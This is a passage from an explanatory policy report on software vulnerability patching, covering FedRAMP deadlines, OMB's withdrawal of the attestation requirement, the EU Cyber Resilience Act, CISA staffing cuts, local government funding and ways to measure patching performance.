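A match also doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the flaw. The appeals archive might include Docslot's files but never start the upload service. FedRAMP's guidance notes that most flaws that scanners find are unlikely to be exploitable in practice. Suppliers can help by publishing a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which marks a product as affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. Buyers should ask for the reason behind each "not affected", because a supplier under pressure may be tempted to overuse it.

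Attackers can sometimes reach internal machines. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging component. Attackers could exploit it on servers with no internet connection, because public websites passed visitors' text to internal servers that logged it. A component list would have shown which servers had the component, but not how visitors' text reached them.

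### Choosing products that will need fewer patches

Contract terms speed up repairs, but buyers can also choose products with fewer flaws. In 2024 CISA and the FBI published the *Secure by Demand Guide*, which lists questions for buyers to ask software suppliers, such as whether the product ships without default passwords, whether security logs cost extra, and which types of flaw the supplier has tried to eliminate.

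Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, Java and Go, eliminate one large type of flaw. In older languages like C, a program can read or write memory that it shouldn't touch, and attackers have long used such mistakes to take over machines. PHP's core is written in C, and one of October's flaws left it using memory that belonged to an earlier request. Google reported in 2024 that memory mistakes had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its programmers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code alone, so a buyer doesn't have to demand a complete rewrite. Buyers can reasonably ask which parts of the product handle data from strangers, what language those parts are written in, and what the supplier plans to do about any parts that aren't memory-safe.

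Memory safety wouldn't have prevented either of the invented flaws in Docslot. A program in any language can run a file it should only store, or fail to check who is asking for a document.

If the suppliers agree, a buyer can now use an AI model to look for flaws in a trial copy of each finalist's product. The number of findings is a poor basis for a decision, because many may be false and a larger product will have more. Confirming one flaw in each product and reporting it to the supplier is more useful, because a supplier that replies the next day with a sensible question will probably do the same after the sale.

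### US federal rules

According to the law firm Covington, BOD 26-04 binds contractors only through their contracts, so CISA told agencies to work out which contracts need changing. According to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), the directive covers government systems on other companies' machines and all kinds of cloud services, including those that FedRAMP has never certified. It doesn't cover all the computers a contractor uses for its own back office.

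Dawson writes in *BOD 26-04 and federal contractors* that agencies make these decisions with their contracting officers. The officers' involvement matters because a new deadline that a CIO and a contractor agree on by email usually has no legal effect. Wiley Rein's lawyers expect the new terms to appear in statements of work, the part of a contract that describes the job.

The White House has meanwhile dropped a common requirement for software suppliers to attest that they follow secure development practices. The Biden administration created a standard form for this after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to network-monitoring software. Agencies had to obtain a signed form from the supplier before using certain software. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as an attempt to standardise how the government evaluated and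 secured its software supply chain.

On 23 January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew that requirement. Its director, Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and complains that it ignored insecure hardware. Under the new policy:

- Agencies must keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and write assurance policies that suit their own risks.
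- They may still use the attestation form.
- They may require suppliers to provide a current component list on request. For a cloud service, the list should describe the live production system.

Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the result as a shift from uniform rules to separate requirements at each agency. At least one agency has already adjusted. The General Services Administration's internal guide, *Managing Enterprise Cybersecurity Risk*, no longer refers to the withdrawn memos.

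OMB's criticism of the form has some merit, because a supplier's signature about its development practices told an agency little about how fast it would fix a particular flaw. But the form gave small agencies a minimum standard they didn't have to negotiate, and now each must write its own. A supplier with 30 agency customers could face 30 different questionnaires, which would be more burdensome than one form. The phrase "on request" also creates a risk, because an agency that first asks for a component list during an emergency may wait days for it.

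### What FedRAMP requires of cloud services

Cloud services have the most detailed federal rules. FedRAMP's new vulnerability rules, mandatory from 7 December 2026, replace the monthly scans that most providers have relied on, which FedRAMP calls insufficient. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets time limits by how much harm a flaw could do to agencies, whether attackers are likely to be able to exploit it, and whether data from the internet can reach it. These are the limits for Class C services, which handle information of moderate sensitivity:

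| Possible harm to agencies | Exploitable and reachable | Exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debilitating for several agencies | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| Debilitating for one, or disruptive for several | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| Disruptive for one | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| Narrow effects | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The shortest limit for Class D, the most sensitive class, is 12 hours. A provider can meet these limits by reducing the possible harm to a lower level, even if the flaw remains.

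The rules say providers "should", not "must", meet these limits and the due dates in the KEV catalog. Providers must look for flaws, evaluate them, respond to them and report to their customers at least monthly. The time limits start only when the provider finishes evaluating a flaw, which Class C providers should do within five days of detecting it. So a provider could take seven days over the worst kind of flaw and stay within FedRAMP's guidance, while CISA's table could give the agency three. FedRAMP says CISA has confirmed that providers who follow the rules will meet the directive's expectations. An agency that needs a firm three-day limit should still put it in its contract.

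The reporting rules are stricter and give buyers more useful information. A provider must tell its agency customers when it detected each flaw, how harmful the flaw is, when it expects to next reduce the risk and whether the repair is overdue. If it won't fully fix or neutralise a flaw within 192 days, it must label the flaw "accepted" and explain why. FedRAMP recommends that agencies concentrate on overdue and accepted flaws that could disrupt an agency or do worse, which keeps the monthly reading manageable.

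Some of this information is public. According to FedRAMP's 2026 changelog, its online marketplace has shown which services are under a corrective plan since July, and has listed the outside products each service depends on since 2 November. A city that can't see the private reports can still check both before it signs a contract. FedRAMP also plans to use its next email test to ask providers about their progress on the new rules, according to a notice of 10 November (FedRAMP, 2026).

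Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014* reports that critics fear providers will race to satisfy the reporting rules without becoming more secure. That could happen, since reports are easier to automate than repairs. Agencies could guard against it by picking one flaw a month that a provider has marked as closed and asking for proof of the fix.

FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, thinks providers who say they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days shouldn't be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

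### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has put many of these duties into law, so buyers there don't have to negotiate for them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), the Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", including baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and other computer programs. It applies to any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based.

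Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws, with an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that both deadlines also apply to severe incidents affecting a product's security. The final report is due 14 days after a fix for an exploited flaw, and a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

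The manufacturer reports once, through an online platform that was live by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). The report goes to ENISA and to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main base. That team passes it to the teams in other countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional cases it can delay doing so, under detailed conditions that the European Commission adopted in December 2025. These conditions matter because a leaked report could expose a flaw that has no patch.

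The Act also requires that customers be told about the flaw, but it doesn't set a deadline in hours. It defines active exploitation more narrowly than CISA does. The Act requires reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission, while CISA's KEV catalog also counts attempts. A flaw could therefore be in the catalog and not yet require a report in Europe, so the sample notice clause covers attempts.

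Many companies may struggle to meet the 24-hour deadline. In *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026), former CISA official Doc McConnell says a bigger obstacle than paperwork is that many companies lack accurate lists of the software in their own products; he considers this lack of visibility the biggest obstacle. His employer, Finite State, sells tools for making such lists, but the claim fits the trouble operators had finding PHP in October. The duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell whether manufacturers are reporting everything they should.

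The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. New products must then ship without known exploitable flaws, and manufacturers must keep a list of at least the top-level components, fix flaws without delay, and provide security updates, free in most cases. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

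The manufacturer must also set a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, and buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy. The manufacturer's responsibility for flaws can end while the product is still running, even though NCSC Ireland describes it as lasting throughout the product's "full operational lifecycle". If a water utility keeps a controller for 20 years and the manufacturer sets a support period of ten, the utility has to negotiate support for the other ten or plan to replace the controller.

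| Product | Must the maker report exploited flaws now? | Will the support period and design rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Docslot, sold in the EU before 11 December 2027 | Yes | No, unless the vendor substantially modifies it |
| Docslot, first sold there after that date | Not yet on the market | Yes |
| The hospital's CT scanner | No, because EU medical device law covers it | No |
| A program that volunteers give away without commercial activity | No | No |

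The first row matters to buyers signing contracts in the next year. A product bought in November 2027 may run until 2035 without the buyer having any legal right to updates, so the contract has to provide one.

The Act treats open-source stewards more lightly than manufacturers. Stewards are foundations and similar bodies that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in projects they help develop, but they can't be fined. ENISA's factsheet lists them beside manufacturers without giving them a separate start date, while ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes stewards as reporting only "once applicable". A later start for stewards seems right, because their duties are in Article 24, and ComplexDiscovery lists only Article 14 and the rules for product-testing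 bodies as starting in 2026. A foundation should confirm this with its national authority.

Buyers outside the EU can benefit as well. A supplier that sells both inside and outside the EU already has to detect exploited flaws and write them up within a day. An American city can ask that supplier to send customers a short warning at the same time, which should take little extra work.

### The UK's voluntary code

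The UK government's voluntary *Software Security Code of Practice*, published in May 2025, sets out 14 principles for companies that sell software to other organisations. They cover secure design, protection of the systems used to build the software, maintenance, and communication with customers. Under the code, suppliers should run a vulnerability disclosure process, provide timely updates and give customers at least a year's notice before support ends.

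The code doesn't define "timely", and suppliers assess their own compliance, so a supplier can follow it and still take more than thirty days to fix a flaw. A British hospital can make the code more useful by writing it into the contract, asking for the supplier's completed self-assessment, and adding its own deadlines. A year's notice that support will end may also be too short for the hospital to get funding for a replacement, run a tender and move its records.

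### Small buyers, fewer bidders and old contracts

A small city has little power to demand any of this. If it pays $6,000 a year for Docslot, and sending customers component lists and early warnings would cost the vendor $60,000 a year, the vendor would rather lose the city. But 200 cities buying together would pay $1.2 million, and the extra work would cost the vendor 5% of that. Cities can build on existing purchasing programs. The General Services Administration lets state and local governments buy technology through many of its federal contracts, and US states run their own joint purchasing body, NASPO ValuePoint. Buyers should check that the supplier's order form doesn't override the security terms in the joint contract.

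Model clauses save legal fees and make a buyer's requests look less unusual. In the United States, the Health Sector Coordinating Council has published contract language for medical devices, and the Edison Electric Institute has published some for electricity companies. A small buyer that can't get a supplier to accept all eight terms could start with notice of exploited flaws, an end date for support and the component list. These cost suppliers the least, and without them the buyer may not know it has a problem.

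Strict terms can also drive away bidders. A three-person company may make the best scheduling software for rural clinics but be unable to promise a fix over a weekend. If only large suppliers can accept the terms, prices will rise, and more buyers will depend on the same few products. Waterman's strict approach makes sense for a cloud service that holds records for several federal agencies, but would be excessive for a website that shows a canteen menu. Buyers can keep the three-day term for software that can be reached from the public internet, let small suppliers meet it with a workaround, and award points for faster repair without excluding every slower bidder. They can also ask bidders to price the short deadline separately, to see how much it adds to the price.

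Contracts already in force are harder to change. The standard US federal terms for commercial products allow changes only if both sides agree in writing. New laws can cover products already on the market, as the EU's reporting duty does. Otherwise, the main opportunity to change the terms is at renewal. An agency with 50 five-year contracts and evenly spread end dates can rewrite ten a year, so 20 will still have the old terms after three years. The agency should therefore list its contracts by exposure as well as by end date, and approach the suppliers of internet-facing systems first. Many federal contracts run for a year at a time with optional extensions, and an agency can tell a supplier that it won't extend without an amendment.

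The agency can also pay for a shorter deadline. Suppose the contractor that runs the benefits website wants $40,000 a year to cut its deadline from ten working days (14 calendar days) to three calendar days. In the earlier example of an exposed web server, each day of delay added $20,000 in expected breach costs, so cutting 11 days would save $220,000. With these invented figures, the amendment is worth buying if the agency expects to need it at least once every five and a half years.

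## Staff, money and accountability

Tighter contracts, staged rollouts and checks for intruders all take staff time. An agency, city or utility that is short of staff can ask CISA for help, but CISA has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. The main group that helps state and local governments defend their networks lost its federal funding later in 2025.

### CISA's staff and budget

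CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 at its latest reported count, according to MeriTalk (2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June 2026 that the agency had about 2,200 and would ideally have 2,800, CyberScoop reports.

Some of the people who left did work that is hard to replace. Bhakta (2026) reports in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* that the cuts reached CISA's red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses before intruders do. DiMolfetta reported on 23 October that Lindsey Cerkovnik, the vulnerability response chief, was leaving after nearly six years.

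The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut $386 million and 867 positions, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Other budget documents give the cut as $707 million or $361 million, possibly because they start from different baselines, as CyberScoop explains. Several of the proposed changes would affect operators directly:

- CISA would carry out about 240 fewer penetration tests for infrastructure operators, a cut of roughly 60%. That implies a fall from about 400 tests to 160.
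- It would lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities.
- Spending on CyberSentry, which watches for intruders on some operators' networks, would fall by 75%. CISA says better technology allows this.
- The agency would gain 53 coordinators to work with states and territories, and $66 million for a programme that protects federal networks.

Congress has so far kept the government running on stopgap bills, so these remain proposals.

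Mullin wants to hire about 600 people at CISA, but several Democrats have pointed out that the budget would eliminate nearly 900 positions. The two plans conflict less than they seem to, because many of the positions counted in the budget are vacant and 2,865 would remain after the cuts. Adding 600 people to the 2,200 who worked there in June would bring the staff to about 2,800, which is below that limit. The more serious disagreement is over which jobs to fill, since CISA could reach 2,800 employees and still send far fewer testers and advisers to water plants.

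Hiring at CISA has been slow. The acting director expected to have nearly 200 job offers out by the end of June (CyberScoop (2026), *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA*). In September, the agency was still preparing to hire about 250 people (Geller (2026), *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Mullin said the larger effort would start once the Senate confirmed a director. CISA has not had a confirmed director since the Biden administration ended. On 19 November, the nominee, Michael LoSapio of the data company Palantir, gave senators few details about his plans (Geller (2026), *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).

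At the House Homeland Security Committee's hearing on 18 November, Mullin said CISA could meet its mission "because of new technology that has come in". Starks reports that Mullin didn't say what technology and had no update on hiring.

Mullin's claim is plausible for some of the work. Software can group duplicate reports, and a model could draft the answers on automation and control that CISA publishes for each flaw. The claim is less convincing for visiting a utility, pressing a vendor that doesn't respond, or helping a small agency search for an intruder. State, local and industry officials told one senator they had seen "reduced responsiveness and support" (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Doubts have come from both parties. Mark Amodei, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee that funds the department, told the White House budget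 director that he didn't think anybody believed CISA was currently robust and effective.

A letter published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) asks the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to find out how the cuts have changed CISA's services and what operators have noticed. As of August, GAO hadn't decided whether to investigate. CISA could answer part of the question itself by publishing its current and 2024 response times for requests for help.

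### Cities, schools, water systems and rural hospitals

The Center for Internet Security runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives its state and local members alerts about attacks, advice on defences and access to monitoring services. Federal subsidies made membership free for more than 20 years. After the Department of Homeland Security cancelled the funding in 2025, the group began to rely on fees, which start at $1,495 a year for bodies with budgets under $25 million, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

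MS-ISAC membership fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 within about eight months, a loss of roughly 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost their access with it. Kentucky left because it judged the membership poor value. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026), written for the group, presents passing 5,000 members as steady growth. That is fair if the count starts with the first paying members, but most of the earlier members have left. Some of them probably used the services very little, but a town that can't afford $1,495 for membership also can't afford to hire someone to read advisories.

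The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) describes a bill that would restore the funding. CISA has also stopped publishing its weekly bulletin of new flaws (Kovacs, 2026). That is a smaller loss, because the KEV catalog is much shorter and a better place for a small team to start.

Federal grants are uncertain too. Congress created the $1 billion State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2021, let it lapse in September 2025, and extended it to 30 January 2026 without new money (StateTech's *Congress Revives State and Local Cyber Grants*, 2025). The House voted in November 2025 to renew the programme through 2033 (NACo's *Congress Considers Bills to Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*). A year later, state technology leaders were still asking Congress to reauthorise it (StateTech's *States to Congress*, 2026).

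State and local associations want $300 million a year, and states must spend at least 80% of their grants on local services, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). That would provide at least $240 million, or about $2,700 for each of the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States, counting school and water districts. This would cover the MS-ISAC fee and perhaps a scanner, but no staff. The money would help much more if states used it to hire teams that many towns share.

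Even the rules on spending existing grants are confusing. In July 2026 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which administers the grants, barred their use for membership fees that include security services, but allowed individual products and services (SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026)). However, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, an undated announcement from the Center for Internet Security, states that grants can pay for membership. A city should get FEMA's current answer in writing before it budgets grant money for membership.

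Other federal money is available to particular kinds of organisation. A three-year, $200 million Federal Communications Commission pilot pays for firewalls and monitoring at schools and libraries. Rural hospitals can ask their state for a share of the $50 billion rural health fund that Congress created in 2025. The fund allows spending on cybersecurity, but hospitals also need it for doctors and equipment. Water utilities can borrow from state revolving funds, though a loan is better suited to replacing a controller than to paying a salary.

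Shared services could make up for some of the missing staff. In September the Center for Internet Security and OpenAI launched a cyber defence pilot for state and local governments (StateScoop, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*, 2026), and California has its own programme. However, the federal budget request would stop CISA from developing a shared-services programme for infrastructure operators.

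### A three-day deadline at a small water utility

Suppose a water utility with one IT employee decides to follow CISA's three-day deadline, although it doesn't have to. A vendor has announced a critical flaw in the two gateways its engineers use to log in remotely. The figures in this example are invented.

| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Read the advisory and find the affected machines | 2 |
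| Test the update on a spare gateway | 4 |
| Copy evidence, back up and install, with a plant operator standing by | 6 |
| Search the evidence for an intruder | 8 |
| Confirm the fix and record it | 2 |
| **Total** | **22** |

If the advisory arrives on a Monday morning, the employee has 24 working hours before the deadline and can just finish by dropping all other work. If it arrives at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the three days include only about eight ordinary working hours, which leaves 14 hours of work for the weekend. The utility misses the deadline if the employee is on holiday.

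One such emergency a month takes 264 hours a year, or about 13% of a full-time job. One a week would take 1,144 hours, or 57%. So at today's pace, the utility may find it harder to have someone available on any given day than to cover the yearly workload.

Fifteen such utilities could share a team of five. At $120,000 a year per person, each utility would pay $40,000 a year, a third of what hiring its own second employee would cost, and someone would always be on call.

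The arrangement is weakest when all fifteen utilities use the same gateway. The team would need to test the update only once, but the other 18 hours of work at each utility bring the total to 274 hours. Five people working 12-hour days have only 180 hours in three days. They could copy the evidence and patch every site first, which takes 154 hours, and search for intruders over the following two days. This would give any intruder already inside a little more time. The utilities also need to agree beforehand which machines the team may restart without asking, or it will lose time trying to reach plant managers for permission.

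### Who answers for failure

| Rules | Who is responsible | Fixed deadline for patches? | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal information security law | The agency head | Yes, through CISA's directives | No fine, but the White House budget office can use its control over spending |
| EU's NIS2 directive | The organisation and its management body | No | For the most important organisations, up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, or more if national law allows |
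| UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | The organisation | No | Up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| New York's financial cybersecurity regulation | The firm, whose top executive and CISO sign its annual compliance filing | No, only "timely" repair based on risk | Fines |

The head of a US agency remains responsible for its security even after delegating the work. An inspector general evaluates each agency's security every year, and the agency reports to Congress. These reports can embarrass an agency, but they come long after it misses a three-day deadline. Contractors may face consequences sooner. In October 2026, Nextgov reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach.

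NIS2 puts more pressure on individuals. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water, as well as central government bodies. Members of the management body must approve the organisation's security measures, oversee them and take training, and national law can hold them liable for failures. As a last resort, authorities can have a chief executive temporarily barred from managing the organisation. That measure doesn't apply to public administration, and each country decides whether to fine its public bodies. A hospital company's chief executive may therefore risk more personally than the head of a ministry. EU banks and insurers have a separate regulation, DORA, which also makes the management body responsible.

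The UK government introduced its bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons held the second reading in January 2026. The bill would extend existing rules for essential services to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and critical suppliers. As introduced, it leaves out central government departments and has no personal duties for directors like those in NIS2. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, so operators should check which duties are in force.

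New York's Department of Financial Services requires each firm's highest-ranking executive and CISO to sign a statement every year. They must either certify that the firm materially complied with the rules or admit that it didn't and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The CISO must also report to the board at least once a year. Having to sign gives executives a good reason to ask about overdue repairs beforehand. Cities and utilities could copy this at almost no cost.

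None of these rules deals well with a leader who asked for money and didn't get it. A CIO who tells the city council in writing that the city needs a second engineer, and what may happen without one, has passed part of the responsibility to the council, which controls the budget. If the council refuses, that decision belongs in the city's register of accepted risks.

### What governments ask of senior leaders

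Six cyber security agency heads from the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* on 22 June 2026. They tell boards and executives that they expect frontier AI to change cyber risk within months. The agency heads want leaders to give their security chiefs authority and resources, and to be confident that protections will work during a real incident.

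The signatories list five actions: expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access, and rehearse for incidents. The advice is sound, and they admit it isn't new. But they give no deadlines, staffing levels or budgets, so a board could accept the advice without changing anything.

*The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*, published by New Zealand's NCSC on 23 April 2026, gives leaders eleven questions to put to their security teams and suggests that they ask for regular reports. Some of the questions can be answered with a document, such as whether the organisation has a disclosure policy and what its last incident exercise found. The two that matter most for staffing are how the team would cope if it had to patch more often, and how better resourcing would improve security.

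Leaders should ask for those last two answers in hours of work, because an answer like "we would struggle" is hard to budget for. An estimate that weekly emergencies would take up 57% of the only IT employee's time, for example, gives leaders a case for joining a shared team.

### Five measures and how staff can game them

A leader also needs a few numbers that show whether things are improving. These five cover most of the work, but staff under pressure can make each look better than it should.

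| Measure | How to game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of internet-facing systems that the organisation knows about | Give the scanner only the addresses already on the list | Have an outsider search from the organisation's name and domains |
| Share of flaws fixed on time, by risk tier | Mark exposed systems as internal, or start the clock late | Check a random sample of the answers and dates |
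| Number of expired exceptions | Renew them all the day before the report | Report each exception's age since the first approval |
| Share of changes that cause an outage | Add dozens of trivial changes to the total | Also report the hours of service lost |
| Time to restore a service | Rehearse on the easiest system, with everyone warned | Let someone outside IT choose the system and the day |

The first measure has an obvious difficulty, because nobody can count the systems they don't know about. But two independent lists allow an estimate. If the organisation's inventory has A systems, an outside scan finds B, and C appear on both lists, then

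estimated total = A × B ÷ C

If the inventory lists 180 systems, the scan finds 150, and 120 appear in both, the estimated total is 225 exposed systems, so the inventory covers about 80% of them. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The estimate will be too low if both lists tend to miss the same systems, such as a forgotten site on a contractor's server.

Even an accurate average repair time can mislead. If a team fixes eight flaws in two days each and has two still open after 200 days, the average for closed flaws is two days because it excludes the open ones. Reporting the share of all ten flaws fixed within three days (80%) and the age of the oldest open flaw (200 days) would show leaders that some flaws still need attention.

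It helps to report the measures together, because a team that skips tests to improve its repair times should have more failed changes, and one that patches less to avoid failed changes will have more late repairs. A small body shouldn't attach pay to any of these numbers, because the person who collects them will often be measuring their own work. A neighbouring city's IT manager could check the numbers once a year in return for the same favour.

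### Should private operators face binding deadlines?

The best argument for binding deadlines is that other people bear much of the harm when an operator is slow to fix a flaw. Customers lose their water or their medical records, and an intruder can use one company's network to reach another's. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on repairs.

Voluntary targets also have a weak record. British businesses took more than three times as long to fix internet-facing systems as the UK's NCSC recommended. Cloud services risked losing their certification if they didn't answer FedRAMP's email test, and 99% answered. The comparison shows that enforcement gets attention, but answering an email is far easier than repairing a gateway, so we can't conclude that enforcement also gets flaws fixed.

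The main argument against fining operators that miss patching deadlines is that some lack the capacity to meet them. An operator with one IT employee can't meet a three-day deadline while that employee is on holiday, whatever the fine. It may install the patch untested and cut off the service, or record the system as internal to escape the deadline. A fine would also take money needed for the repair.

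Legal challenges can stop a binding rule. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of public water systems. Three states and two water associations sued, a federal appeals court paused the requirement, and the agency withdrew it that October. The associations objected partly to the cost to small systems.

Binding deadlines make most sense for large operators with staff on call, such as banks, telecoms companies and major hospital groups. A rule could give them three days to fix the most dangerous exposed flaws, and count a workaround that ends the exposure as a fix. Where a patch might stop the service or endanger people, the rule could accept a dated plan with an executive's name on it, following the electricity industry's approach.

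Legislators could start by giving small operators duties that one person can carry out during normal working hours: keep a list of internet-facing systems, name someone to receive warnings, and take industrial controllers off the public internet. In the recent attacks on US water plants, intruders got in through exposed controllers without sophisticated exploits, so taking controllers off the public internet might prevent more harm than a patching deadline. Legislators could add the three-day deadline once a state has paid for a shared team that can meet it.
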